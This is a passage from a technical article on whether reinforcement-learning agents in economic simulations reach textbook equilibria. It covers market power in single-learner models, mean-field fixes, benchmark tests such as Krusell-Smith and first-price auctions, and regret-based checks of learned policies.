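| Price-takers | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.00 |

With twenty firms, the price is still 43% above cost, so twenty learning firms that reached their Nash equilibrium exactly would not reproduce the competitive market.

The problem is worst in models that use one "representative" firm to stand for thousands of identical ones. QuantEcon's *Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, an online lecture in computational economics, explains how to keep such a firm from behaving like a monopolist. The economist first works out what the firm would do if it could not affect total output, and then sets total output equal to the firm's output. In the Cournot market this gives a price of 1. If the economist equates the two outputs before solving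 the firm's problem, the firm behaves like a monopolist and the price is 5.50. In the lecture's example, where firms also pay to change their output, long-run output is about 2,000 in the competitive market and 1,000 under a monopolist. A simulator with one learning firm equates the outputs too early by default, because the price responds to the firm's output.

### A learner that was the whole job market

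Chen and Zhang (2025), in *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium*, show how large the resulting error can be. In their model, firms pay to post vacancies, and it takes time for vacancies and unemployed workers to find each other. When market tightness, the number of vacancies per unemployed worker, is higher, vacancies take longer to fill and wages are higher. With parameters chosen to match Japan, the model's competitive equilibrium has a tightness of 0.78 and an unemployment rate of 3.3%.

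They then trained a neural network to run the firm. In each period, the network observed employment and unemployment and chose how many vacancies to post. Its reward was output minus wages and vacancy costs. The simulator calculated tightness by dividing the firm's own vacancies by the number of unemployed workers.

Over five runs, tightness settled near 0.1, and the firm earned more than the competitive profit of 0.168 per period. It had learned that posting fewer vacancies lowers the wage it pays all its workers. Economists call a dominant buyer that holds down prices this way a monopsonist. Putting a tightness of 0.1 into the model's equations gives a wage of about 0.7 instead of 0.83, and a profit of about 0.3. However, the formula for the probability of filling a vacancy then gives nearly 1.9, when a probability cannot exceed 1. Unemployment could be anywhere from 7% to 13% depending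 on how the program handles that.

Chen and Zhang also describe a bias in how the learner values time. Let c be the cost of posting a vacancy for one period and q the probability of filling it, so that a hire costs c/q on average. A share λ of workers leave each period, and money earns interest at a rate r. In the economic model, the firm hires until the profit from one more worker, per period, has fallen to

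(r + λ) × c/q

The λ part is the cost of replacing workers who leave, and the r part is the interest the firm gives up by spending money on hiring.

Chen and Zhang start from the learner's profit in a steady state. Keeping one more worker permanently means replacing a share λ of a worker each period, which costs λ × c/q, with no interest term. The cost in the economic model is (r + λ) × c/q, which is larger by a factor of 1 + r/λ. With r = 0.01 and λ = 0.0144, this factor is 1.69, so the hiring cost in the learner's problem would be about 40% too low. Chen and Zhang correct for this by multiplying the vacancy cost in the reward by 1.69.

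This derivation is doubtful because it compares steady states, which ignores the delay between paying for a vacancy and profiting from the hire. The learner maximises discounted reward, which accounts for that delay. Spending c today brings in q workers on average next period. If each earns the firm m per period until they leave, and the discount factor is 1/(1 + r), those profits are worth qm/(r + λ) today. Setting this equal to c gives m = (r + λ) × c/q, which is already the economic condition, so no correction is needed. Any bias would be small, because leaving the interest out of the model's equations raises tightness only from 0.78 to about 0.80, while market power lowers it to 0.1.

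### Holding the market fixed during training

To remove the market power, Chen and Zhang use a mean-field method:

1. Guess a value for market tightness.
2. Train the firm while the simulator holds tightness at that value, so that the firm cannot affect it.
3. Simulate a population of firms that all use the learned policy, and calculate the tightness they create.
4. Repeat with the new value until the two agree.

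With both the mean-field method and the higher vacancy cost, tightness fluctuated around 0.78. Chen and Zhang also tried each correction alone. With only the higher vacancy cost, the firm still suppressed hiring and tightness stayed far below 0.78, as expected, because a higher cost does not remove market power. With only the mean-field method, tightness was too high. This is harder to explain, because a firm that solved its discounted problem exactly would reach 0.78 without the higher cost and about 0.75 with it. The overshoot may come from imperfect training.

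The repeated updating may not settle either. Chen and Zhang prove that it does if the firm's policy and the market both respond mildly enough to changes, but they cannot verify this condition for neural networks. QuantEcon warns that repeatedly updating beliefs in its own model may not settle either. The wheat growers who always expected last year's price to return updated their beliefs in a similar way, and their market never settled.

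The solution the agents find can depend on how quickly the market responds during training. *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems* (Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière, 2020) presents an algorithm that updates both an agent's Q-table and an estimate of the whole population's behavior. If the estimate changes much more slowly than the table, the agent learns a best response to an almost fixed population, and the algorithm approaches a Nash equilibrium of the mean-field limit. If the estimate changes much faster, any change in the agent's policy immediately changes the estimate, as if everyone had made the same change, and the algorithm approaches the policy that is best for the group. In the Cournot market, that is the policy of a cartel, with a price of 5.50 instead of 1. *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*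 (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence for models with finitely many states and actions, using a separate version of the algorithm for each solution.

Chen and Zhang's result applies less to simulations with many agents. Their untreated learner employs the entire workforce, so it has as much market power as a firm can have. If market power in hiring faded as quickly as it does in the Cournot market, each of a hundred firms would have a markup only about 2% as large as the monopolist's. Chen and Zhang did not train several firms in the same market because they considered multi-agent training too slow and unstable. Their tightness of 0.1 therefore shows a risk in simulators with a single representative firm, but it is a poor estimate of the tightness that a hundred learning firms would produce.

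### Many firms, few rivals

A hundred firms can still have considerable market power if each customer deals with only a few of them. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, 100 firms sell consumer goods, but each household visits only a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest first. Between 1 and 20 of the firms are Q-learners, and the rest follow a rule of thumb. The learners observe how their price compares with the market average and how their output compares with demand, then adjust their price and output. Their reward is their profit, with a large penalty for going bankrupt.

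When households visited only two or three firms, a single learner produced very little and charged extremely high prices, because some households had nowhere cheaper to go. When households visited more firms, the learner switched to what Brusatin and colleagues call dumping, keeping its price just below its competitors' and selling large quantities. The number of firms each household visited mattered more here than the total number of firms.

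Brusatin and colleagues also fixed the number of visits at five and added more learners. When the learners shared one Q-table, one or two of them dumped, but three or more charged roughly the market price, sold moderate amounts and earned much less. The researchers call this strategy "perfect competition" but acknowledge that this stretches the term. Most firms in this market still follow the rule of thumb, so their average price may differ from the competitive equilibrium price. The paper does not compare the learners' prices with their production costs, which would help show whether their pricing is competitive.

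Average profits were higher when each learner had its own Q-table than when learners shared one. With separate tables, three learners could all continue dumping. With four, some dumped while others followed the market price, and from fifteen on, a third group charged high prices. Learners that share a table cannot specialise in this way because they must act alike in the same situation. Sharing also changed the macroeconomic conclusions. Total output rose with any number of learners, but the economy became less stable than in the original model when learners dumped, because dumping pushed rule-following firms towards bankruptcy, and more stable when learners followed the market price. The success of dumping depends on competitors that never change their rule, but real firms would probably respond if a rival undercut them for years.

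Firms that imitate each other can end up with competitive prices even when there are only two. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) compares two ways of learning in Cournot markets. Firms that always play a best response to their rivals' last outputs reach the Nash equilibrium. Firms that copy the most profitable output of the last period, and occasionally make mistakes, reach the competitive outcome in the long run.

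In the two-firm market, each firm sells 3 units in the Nash equilibrium and earns 9 dollars. Suppose one sells 4 units by mistake. The price falls from 4 to 3, so this firm earns 8 dollars and its rival earns 6. The mistake cost the firm a dollar, but it now earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it. Further mistakes can push output up until each firm sells 4.5 units at a price of 1. A firm that then sells more or less than 4.5 units earns less than its rival, so the rival doesn't copy it. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, attributes the difference between the two kinds of learning to a "spite effect", in which an action hurts the others more than it hurts the firm that takes it. A training method that copies the policies of the most successful agents could have the same effect.

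Ding and colleagues also let firms change how they learn. All firms eventually use the same rule, but it can be either one, so either the Nash or the competitive outcome can survive in the long run. In laboratory experiments they review, people use both rules, in proportions that depend on the information they receive.

### Equilibria with wrong or limited beliefs

Learning agents may also lack the rational expectations that textbook models assume. In a self-confirming equilibrium, agents do the best they can given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. They can still be wrong about things they never observe. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) traces the idea to Battigalli (1987) and, independently, to Fudenberg and Levine (1993).

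The two wheat growers can be in a self-confirming equilibrium. Ignoring the weather, suppose each grower believes that the price will be 50 however much it produces. Each then produces 25 tonnes, and the price is 50 every season. The belief is false, because either grower could raise the price and earn more by producing less, but neither ever tries it.

A Q-learning program explores at random, so it would eventually try an action that people avoid. This makes it harder for learning agents to remain in an equilibrium that people who experiment less might never leave. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* notes that more wrong beliefs can survive when people receive less informative feedback, and that greater risk aversion also allows more of these equilibria.

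Experimenting does not help if the agents' forecasts ignore something important. The wheat growers in a restricted perceptions equilibrium, for example, always expect a price of 50, although the price averages 45 in the year after a 10-tonne surplus. They are too optimistic after every surplus and too pessimistic after every shortage. They could experiment with different outputs for years without discovering this, because their forecasts never take the weather into account. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) provides a general framework for agents who have the wrong model of the world and may hold false beliefs even if they keep experimenting.

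A grower might gain little by noticing the pattern. If many small growers share the land, one who expected a price of 45 after such a surplus, while everyone else expected 50, would produce 10% less and earn only 1.25% more that season. The grower can profit by deviating if it can observe the weather and respond to it, but not if it has to choose one output for all seasons.

Moll classifies rational expectations equilibrium and restricted perceptions equilibrium as special cases of self-confirming equilibrium. The two never coincide, because agents with restricted perceptions use a forecasting rule that cannot produce the rational forecast.

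Independent learning can lead to a similar kind of equilibrium. An independent learner ignores the other learners, and Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, treat this as a belief about its environment that may be false. They prove that, under mild conditions, each agent's estimates of the value of its actions converge if all agents hold their policies fixed for long enough. In what they call a subjective equilibrium, every agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own estimates. They give an algorithm that reaches such an equilibrium if the agents can observe how the population is distributed across states. With more limited observations, the equilibrium may not exist. An agent in a subjective equilibrium might still gain from a policy that remembers more or uses information the agent has ignored.

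Similar gaps can appear when researchers compute an equilibrium. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) points out that if a program enforces the equilibrium conditions only in the states its simulation visits, the result is self-confirming "in a computational sense". Agents trained only on ordinary years might behave arbitrarily in a banking crisis, even if they passed every test on ordinary years.

### Telling a finding from an error

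A researcher whose agents depart from the textbook equilibrium could argue that the textbook is wrong, since real firms have market power and real people forecast from limited information. Matching one number is not enough to settle whether it is. Chen and Zhang's competitive model reproduces Japan's tightness of 0.78 because they chose the vacancy cost to match it. This is no evidence that Japanese employers lack market power, since a monopsony model with a different vacancy cost could probably match the same number.

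One test is whether market power shrinks as the number of firms grows. A hundred learning firms in the Cournot market should charge about 1.09 if they reach the Nash equilibrium. If they charge 3, their individual market power cannot explain the price. They may not have finished learning, or they may have learned to keep prices high together. The researcher also needs to justify the number of firms and the number of rivals that customers compare, because a single simulated employer might be a reasonable model of a mining town but not of a national labor market such as Japan's.

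Researchers can measure the effect of market power by training the agents once with prices that respond to each agent and once with prices held fixed during training. Data on real markets can then help show which version is closer to reality. In the Cournot market, a tax of 1 dollar per unit raises the price by a full dollar if firms are price-takers, by 67 cents if there are two firms, and by 50 cents if there is one. Past tax changes could therefore provide evidence of market power, although the price rise also depends on the shape of the demand curve and on how costs change with output.

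To test whether limited information affects the result, researchers can retrain the agents with more to observe. When *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* let households use past prices as well as current ones, the solution barely changed. If extra information does change the result, the next step is to check whether real people make the predicted mistakes. For example, growers in the restricted perceptions equilibrium expect too high a price after every surplus, and a survey of real growers' forecasts could show whether they do the same.

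Some departures from the economic model depend on how the researcher set up the training. Brusatin and colleagues' learners were more competitive when they shared a Q-table than when they learned separately. Most real firms make their own decisions, which is a reason to prefer separate tables, but a shared table might better represent firms that buy pricing software from the same supplier.

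## Tests against models whose equilibrium is already known

Economists can calculate the equilibrium of some models without learning agents, either from a formula or with an established numerical method. Researchers can use these models to detect the errors described in the last section. If agents trained in one of them settle on a different outcome, the training or the set-up has changed the problem. If the agents reach the known equilibrium, researchers have some reason to trust the same method on similar models, though how much depends on what they compared, because a wrong policy can reproduce several of the right statistics.

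### One household with a known saving rule

Real business cycle (RBC) models explain booms and recessions as the response of households and firms to changes in productivity. In the simplest version, a single household owns the economy's capital (its machines and buildings) and combines it with labour to produce output:

Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

Here K is capital, L is labour and A is technology, which fluctuates over time. The exponent α, which Gabriele and colleagues set to 0.36, determines how much capital contributes. In each period the household decides how much to consume and how much to keep as capital for the next.

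If capital wears out completely after one period, there is a formula for the best policy. The household's reward from consuming c is log c, so giving up a little consumption costs 1/c per unit. A unit saved raises next period's output by αY′/K′, where the primes mark next period's values, and each unit of that output is worth β/c′ today. The household should save until the cost equals the benefit:

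1/c = β × (αY′/K′) × (1/c′)

If the household always saves a share s of output, then c = (1 − s)Y, c′ = (1 − s)Y′ and K′ = sY. Substituting these gives s = αβ. The household should therefore consume a fraction 1 − αβ of its output in good times and bad, which is 65.8% when β is 0.95.

Gabriele and colleagues trained a simulated household without giving it any of this information. In their simulator, MARL-BC, a neural network sets the fraction to consume and the time spent working. After about 10,000 training steps, both had approximately reached their optimal values, and they stayed there. The researchers then made capital wear out at 2.5% per period, which is more realistic but leaves no formula for the optimal values. They therefore compared the network's results with those from Dynare, a program many economists use to solve such models, and the two again agreed.

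They also raised productivity suddenly and tracked consumption as the economy returned to normal. The learned response matched Dynare's to within the variation between training runs. This is a better test than comparing average consumption, because a household could consume the right amount on average and still react wrongly to a boom.

In the last section, one firm employed the whole workforce and learned to hold down wages. The single household in MARL-BC cannot profit in this way. It receives all the wages and interest, which always add up to total output, so it gains nothing by raising one at the expense of the other, and its best policy is the same as in the competitive equilibrium. The RBC model is therefore a good test of whether an algorithm can solve one agent's problem, but not of how several learners affect each other.

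### Twenty households that can lose their jobs

In Krusell and Smith's 1998 model, many households start out identical but lose and find jobs at random. They cannot buy insurance against unemployment, so they save. The whole economy also switches between good periods, when 4% of households are unemployed, and bad ones, when 10% are.

To predict wages and interest, households in the model forecast total capital from its current value, using one straight line (in logarithms) for good periods and another for bad ones. Krusell and Smith found the lines by repeating four steps:

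1. Guess the two lines.
2. Calculate the best saving policy for a household that believes them.
3. Simulate many households that follow this policy, and fit new lines to the results.
4. Start again with the new lines, until they stop changing.

The final lines fitted almost perfectly because most of the capital belongs to households rich enough to save nearly the same fraction of any extra dollar. Moving wealth from one of them to another hardly changes total saving, so a household loses very little by ignoring how wealth is distributed.

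Gabriele and colleagues trained 20 households in this economy with a shared neural network. Each household observed its own capital, whether it had a job, total capital and the state of technology, and chose what fraction of its wealth to consume. The researchers did not program the households to expect a linear relationship between total capital in one period and the next, but one emerged. In the training run that the paper presents, a line fitted to this relationship had an R² above 0.99, meaning that it explained more than 99% of the variation. The learned policy also had the right general shape. Rich households all consumed a similar fraction of their wealth, and the fraction rose steeply for poor ones.

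The wealth distribution matched the original study less well. The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, where every household owns the same amount, to 1, where one household owns everything. It was 0.08 before training and 0.18 afterwards, compared with 0.25 in the original study.

This gap is hard to interpret because the two economies have different settings. Krusell and Smith used a discount factor of 0.99 per quarter, while MARL-BC uses 0.95 per period, which makes its households much less patient. Technology also varies by 2% around its average in MARL-BC, compared with 1% in the original. Even a perfect solution of the MARL-BC economy need not have a Gini of 0.25, so the learned result should be compared with a conventional solution at the same settings.

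With only 20 households, market power could also affect the results. Suppose one household supplies an average amount of labour but owns twice the average capital. If it saves more, it lowers the interest rate on everything it owns. By the model's equations, the return on its extra saving is about 3% below what a price-taker would expect. A rich household that learned this would save a little less, which would reduce inequality. With 200 households, the effect would be a tenth as large.

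### The same economy with 200 and 100,000 households

Montagnani and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with more households and more training runs, using their much faster version of the simulator. Aldo Glielmo worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

Training used 200 households. The economy was then simulated afresh using the frozen policy, with learning and exploration switched off, and the last 50 of 200 periods were measured. The R² was 0.992 in good periods and 0.995 in bad ones. With 100,000 households, it was 1.000 in both.

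These R² values are weak evidence that households save optimally. Suppose every household always consumed 15% of its wealth, whatever its circumstances. Next period's capital would then be 85% of the sum of today's output and today's capital after depreciation. Over the economy's normal range, this relationship is very close to a straight line, so in a large population the R² would be nearly 1 even though no household was optimising.

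The untrained network in Montagnani and colleagues' experiment behaved much like this. It had every household consume about half its wealth, and R² was already 0.836 in good periods and 0.945 in bad ones. The higher R² with 100,000 households than with 200 doesn't show that the policy got better either, because random job losses average out in a larger population, which removes scatter around the line whatever the policy.

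Inequality is a harder test, because households that all consumed 15% of their wealth would end up much more equal than those of Krusell and Smith. Montagnani and colleagues found a Gini of 0.22 in the main run with 200 households. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the average was 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.05, so neither 0.18 nor 0.25 would be an unusual result. But a standard deviation of 0.05 is a quarter of the average. With 200 households and 50 periods, luck in who loses a job should mostly average out, so much of the variation probably comes from differences between the learned policies. If so, ten runs of the same program gave noticeably different answers about inequality in an economy where the conventional method gives one. (The paper goes on to fit a version of the model to real wealth inequality, which is a separate question.)

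The average level of capital can also be checked easily by hand. Without shocks, households stop adding to their capital when its return, after depreciation, just compensates them for waiting. With the paper's settings, this happens when capital is about 11.3. In the simulation with 200 households, capital settled at about 13, or 15% higher. Some excess is expected, because households that can lose their jobs should save more as a precaution. Checking whether 15% is the right amount would require a conventional solution of the same economy.

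### Learning about prices and nothing else

Households in MARL-BC learn everything by trial and error, including that saving more today leaves them richer tomorrow. Yucheng Yang, Chiyuan Wang, Andreas Schaab and Benjamin Moll argue in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* that this wastes information, since real households know their own budgets. The households in their model start out knowing their budgets and the odds that their income will rise or fall, and use simulations only to learn about prices.

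The policy is a table that lists how much to consume for each combination of wealth, income, current prices and economic conditions. The program improves it in a loop:

1. Simulate the whole economy several hundred times with the current table, and find the prices that clear the markets in every period.
2. Calculate how a small change to each entry would affect a household's discounted reward if prices stayed exactly as they were in the simulations.
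3. Change every entry slightly in the direction that raises the reward, and repeat until the table stops changing.

The calculation holds prices fixed, so households cannot learn to manipulate them. This removes the market power that distorted results in the last section. The table includes only current prices, so the method finds a restricted perceptions equilibrium.

The program solved the Krusell-Smith model in about 57 seconds on a single graphics processor. It took 75 seconds to solve a model by Mark Huggett in which households can only lend to and borrow from each other, so the interest rate must make their total saving zero. This condition slows down conventional methods, which search for the right interest rate repeatedly. The program instead uses the table, which lists what each household would save at every interest rate, to add up these amounts and pick the rate at which they cancel.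 According to an account that the paper cites, several teams agreed to solve both models for a 2010 journal issue, but the organisers dropped the Huggett model with economy-wide shocks because no team could solve it. A third model, which adds firms that find it costly to change their prices, took just over three minutes.

In the strictest of the paper's several accuracy tests, the interest rate in the Huggett model followed a process that households knew and could not affect, so a standard method could find the best policy. The learned consumption policy was almost indistinguishable from the standard method's.

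For the full Krusell-Smith economy, the paper compares its results with those of DeepHAM, a neural-network method that approximates rational expectations. The two economies started from the same distribution of wealth and received the same shocks, and their total consumption and capital followed nearly identical paths. The paper does not compare the policies, because DeepHAM's households respond to the whole distribution of wealth, while the paper's own households respond only to prices.

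Total saving can match the known equilibrium even when individual households' policies do not. If poor households save 10 dollars too little and rich households 10 dollars too much, the errors cancel in the total. Such errors don't matter for forecasting national investment, but they do matter for predicting how a tax on savings affects the poor. It is somewhat reassuring that the same algorithm matched individual policies in the simpler test, but in that test nobody's saving affected the interest rate.

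The check on the model with costly price changes is weaker still. The learned policies have the shapes that theory predicts. Ten training runs also agreed closely except at high levels of wealth, which households rarely reach, but the runs could all share the same error.

### Moll's criteria and the realism of learning

Moll has proposed three criteria for any replacement for rational expectations in models with many different households. The model must be feasible to compute, fit the evidence on how people form expectations, and be at least partly immune to the Lucas critique. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* claims to meet the criteria on computation and the Lucas critique, but not the one on evidence. The claim about the Lucas critique is reasonable, since a researcher can retrain the households under a new tax system, as Farmer proposed.

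According to the paper's conclusion, its households differ from human learners in two ways. They revise their plans only after seeing hundreds of complete economic histories, while real people live through one. They also give every simulated history equal weight, but real people appear to give extra weight to their own experiences, such as high inflation in their youth. A realistic theory would need to include such biases and let people learn as events unfold.

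A method that reproduces the rational expectations outcome in the Krusell-Smith test makes the same predictions there as the theory Moll wants to replace, so evidence against those predictions would count equally against both. The method may be an excellent way to solve the model, but passing the test does not show that it is more realistic.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, places a neural-network household in a well-known model of how monetary and fiscal policy interact. Economists had already studied this model with adaptive learning, in which people keep re-estimating a forecasting rule as new data arrive. Adaptive learners reach the equilibrium under only some combinations of the two policies. The neural-network household started with no knowledge of the economy and learned to solve the model under all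 these combinations, including those where adaptive learners fail.

Economists sometimes use learning to choose between equilibria, dismissing those that people could not plausibly learn. If one kind of learner reaches an equilibrium and another does not, that argument needs evidence about which of them real people resemble, and knowing the equilibrium in advance cannot provide that evidence.

### Auctions with a known bidding rule

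In the macroeconomic tests, each household has little or no influence on the others. Auctions are a better test of strategic learning because every bid directly affects what the other bidders can win.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose there are two bidders, and each privately values the item at some amount between 0 and 100 dollars, with every amount equally likely. If your rival always bids half their value, a bid of b dollars (up to 50) wins with probability b/50. If you value the item at v dollars, your expected profit is

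(v − b) × b/50

which is highest when b = v/2. Bidding half your value is therefore the best response to a rival who does the same, and this is the equilibrium. With n bidders, the rule is to bid (n − 1)/n of your value. Economists call this a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, because each bidder knows how likely the others' values are but not what they are.

Formulas like this exist only for simple auctions, so researchers have tried using algorithms to learn the bidding rules instead. In 2021, Martin Bichler and colleagues introduced a method in which neural networks turn values into bids and improve by playing against each other. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) replaces the networks with a simpler algorithm that divides possible values and bids into a grid and adjusts the probability of each bid. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) applies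 neural networks to auctions where people can bid on bundles of items. Its convergence proof covers only a special type of network, but ordinary networks also reached the equilibrium in its experiments.

These results are better than theory would suggest. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, point out that first-price auctions are not monotone, so the usual convergence proofs for gradient methods do not apply. No-regret learning guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium on average. For some value distributions, some of these equilibria are far from the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and a finer grid of bids does not remove them.

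Bürgermeister and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Gradient learners avoid some mistakes that a coarse correlated equilibrium allows, because each small step shifts probability between bids in only certain ways. The researchers define a stricter equilibrium in which bidders also cannot gain from these shifts. In many of the auctions they studied, the outcomes that satisfied it moved closer together as the grid became finer, which suggests that gradient learners must end up near the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. They leave a full proof of convergence as an open problem. For pricing, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) gives explicit guarantees that the final policies converge, but only in one class of games and for sellers who learn symmetrically.

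A small change to the rules can make the same algorithm fail. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid, including the losers. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025), the algorithm reached the equilibrium of such an auction when bidders' values were private, but not when everyone knew all the values. With known values, equilibrium requires bidders to randomise, as in matching pennies, where gradient learners circled the equilibrium without reaching it. Testing the algorithm only with private values would not have revealed this failure.

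Average revenue in a simulated auction can be close to the equilibrium prediction even when revenue in most individual runs is not. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) divides the seller's revenue from Q-learning bidders by the revenue that equilibrium theory predicts. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal. When each bidder's value stayed constant, the ratio averaged 1.079, but its standard deviation was 0.403, so revenue in individual runs was often far above or below the prediction. When values varied and tended to be high or low together, the average was 1.028 and the standard deviation 0.111.

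It also matters whether researchers compare profits, bids or revenue, because a small loss of profit for the agents can accompany a large error in the revenue that an economist cares about. Suppose you value the item at 50 dollars and your rival follows the equilibrium rule. Your best bid is 25 dollars, which gives an expected profit of 12.50 dollars. If you bid 30, you expect 12 dollars. Your bid is 20% too high, but your profit is only 4% below the best possible, so a learning algorithm gets only a weak signal to correct the mistake. If both bidders always bid 20% too much, though, the seller's revenue is also 20% too high.

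### Supply and demand in a fruit market

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) tested whether learning agents would reproduce economic behaviour in a world with no price formula. In this two-dimensional world, called Fruit Market, agents walk around, pick apples and bananas, and trade with other agents nearby. Each agent is good at producing one fruit but gets more reward from eating the other, so both sides can gain from trade. The agents started training with no built-in knowledge of what their actions did or that the other figures on the map had goals of their own.

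The agents in Johanson and colleagues' study learned to produce, trade and consume fruit, and prices responded to scarcity. The researchers varied how often apple trees and banana trees appeared, and recorded how many apples the agents sold and at what price in bananas. The results gave a downward-sloping demand curve and an upward-sloping supply curve. When apples and bananas grew in different regions, each fruit was cheaper where it was plentiful, and some agents learned to buy it there and carry it to where it cost more.

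This is a weaker test than the others because there was no calculated equilibrium to match. The paper reports that production, consumption and prices "largely" moved in the directions that economics predicts, but it does not show that an apple cost as many bananas as it should have. The direction alone proves little about how well the agents had learned. Suppose banana farmers always spend 60 bananas on apples. Each apple costs 2 bananas if 30 are for sale and 1 banana if 60 are, so demand slopes down even though the farmers aren't making any decisions.

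Learning to carry fruit between regions is better evidence, since an agent has to plan a whole trip to profit from it. Johanson and colleagues wanted to find out which features of a world lead agents to discover new behaviour, not to build an economic model.

The environment also supplied the trust that trading requires, so the agents only had to learn to use a market. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents chose from 19 trade offers that the researchers had written. Once another agent accepted an offer, the environment carried out the exchange automatically, so neither side could take fruit without completing its part of the trade. When agents could only drop fruit and pick it up, they learned not to give any away, and no trade developed.

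### Just beyond the known case

Researchers usually test a method on a model that has already been solved, then add a feature that makes the model more realistic and rely on the earlier success as evidence that the method still works. *Equilibrium World Models* shows that this can quickly go wrong. It studies neural networks trained to satisfy a model's equilibrium conditions. These networks are not reinforcement learning agents, but they too usually train on the situations that their own policy produces.

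The paper starts with the growth model in which a household should save a share αβ of its output. A standard network solves it almost perfectly. The paper then adds a rare disaster that has a 0.2% chance of starting each period and cuts output by 45% while it lasts. In this version, capital also wears out slowly, and households cannot turn it back into consumption goods. After training, the network's average error in the equilibrium condition was about 0.03% in normal times and 0.5% in disasters, and the worst error was about 3%. Including more disasters in the training data cut the average error in disasters by a factor of seven.

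An error of half a percent would be acceptable for many purposes, but in a larger model with several countries, the same approach of training networks only on their own simulations did not reach a verified solution from any random starting point. When the training also included rare and stressed conditions, the networks reached one from nearly all of their starting points.

Gabriele and colleagues also went beyond their benchmark by giving the households in the 20-household economy different returns on capital. In the most unequal version, three households earned no interest, and the Gini index rose to 0.61. These three households learned to consume almost all of their wealth in every period. Economists call this living hand to mouth and often build it into their models as an assumption, so Gabriele and colleagues present its emergence from learning as a success.

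The policy looks wrong for this economy, however. Unemployed households earn no wage, and these three have no interest income either. If such a household always consumes 99% of its wealth, its consumption falls by a factor of about 100 when it loses its job, which lowers its reward by log 100, or 4.6. At least 4% of households are unemployed at any time, so this lowers the average reward by at least 0.18 per period, as much as a permanent 17% cut in consumption would. A household that kept half a period's wages in reserve would lose only about 1% of a period's wages to depreciation and would avoid most of that loss in reward.

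The learned policy may be less extreme than the paper's description suggests, or the network, which all 20 households shared, may have had too little experience with the three unusual ones. The earlier match with Krusell and Smith does not help decide between these possibilities, because no household in their economy earned zero interest. Gabriele and colleagues say conventional methods cannot handle this much variety, but Montagnani and colleagues, who study a similar extension, write that classical methods can still solve the rational expectations version of their economies. A conventional solution for the three groups would show how much these households should save.

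## Checking whether any agent could gain by changing its policy

Most simulated economies have no known equilibrium to compare the agents with, but researchers can still test the agents' learned policies. They let one agent at a time search for a better policy while the others' policies stay fixed, and measure how much it gains. If no agent can gain, the learned policies are a Nash equilibrium of the simulated economy, however the agents were trained.

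### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Let uᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) be the reward that agent i expects if it follows policy π′ while the others keep their policies π₋ᵢ. If its current policy is πᵢ, its regret is

regretᵢ = max uᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where the maximum is over every policy π′ it could follow. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, define the regret of a whole profile as the largest regret of any agent in it. If this is no more than ε, the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

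Researchers can estimate an agent's current reward by averaging it over many simulation runs. The maximum reward it could get by changing its policy is much harder to estimate, because no known method is guaranteed to find the best neural-network policy. So they train a new policy by reinforcement learning while holding the other agents' policies fixed, and use its reward in place of the maximum. If the new policy falls short of the best response, the measured regret is too small.

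Suppose a simulated firm earns 100. After a week of training, the best deviation found earns 103, but the best possible policy would earn 117. The measured regret is 3 and the true regret is 17, so a researcher can correctly report that the firm could gain at least 3%, but not at most 3%. The measured regret also shrinks as the search gets worse, so a researcher who trains the deviating firm for an hour instead of a week may report what looks like a better equilibrium. If the firm got stuck because its algorithm explored too little, the same algorithm may well get stuck again when it searches for a deviation.

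In small games, a computer can find the exact best response. *NashDreamer* (2026) does this by working through every possible course of play in games such as Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, which is noughts and crosses with each player's moves hidden from the other. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does it for randomly generated Markov games, but notes that this is feasible only when a table can list every state. For video games, it instead trains an "exploiter", a single learner that tries to beat the frozen policy. A table also cannot list every state of an economy whose households can hold any amount of savings.

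### Turning a simulation into a small game

Empirical game-theoretic analysis makes the search manageable by limiting each agent to a short list of policies. Researchers simulate combinations of these policies, record the average payoffs in a table, and solve the table as an ordinary game.

Wellman and colleagues give an example with three bidders and three first-price auctions, held one after another. Before each auction, a bidder works out how much the next item would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount, either 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Because the bidders are interchangeable, there are only ten distinct combinations of fractions. If all three use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so no bidder gains by switching. This is the only equilibrium of the small game in which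 nobody randomises.

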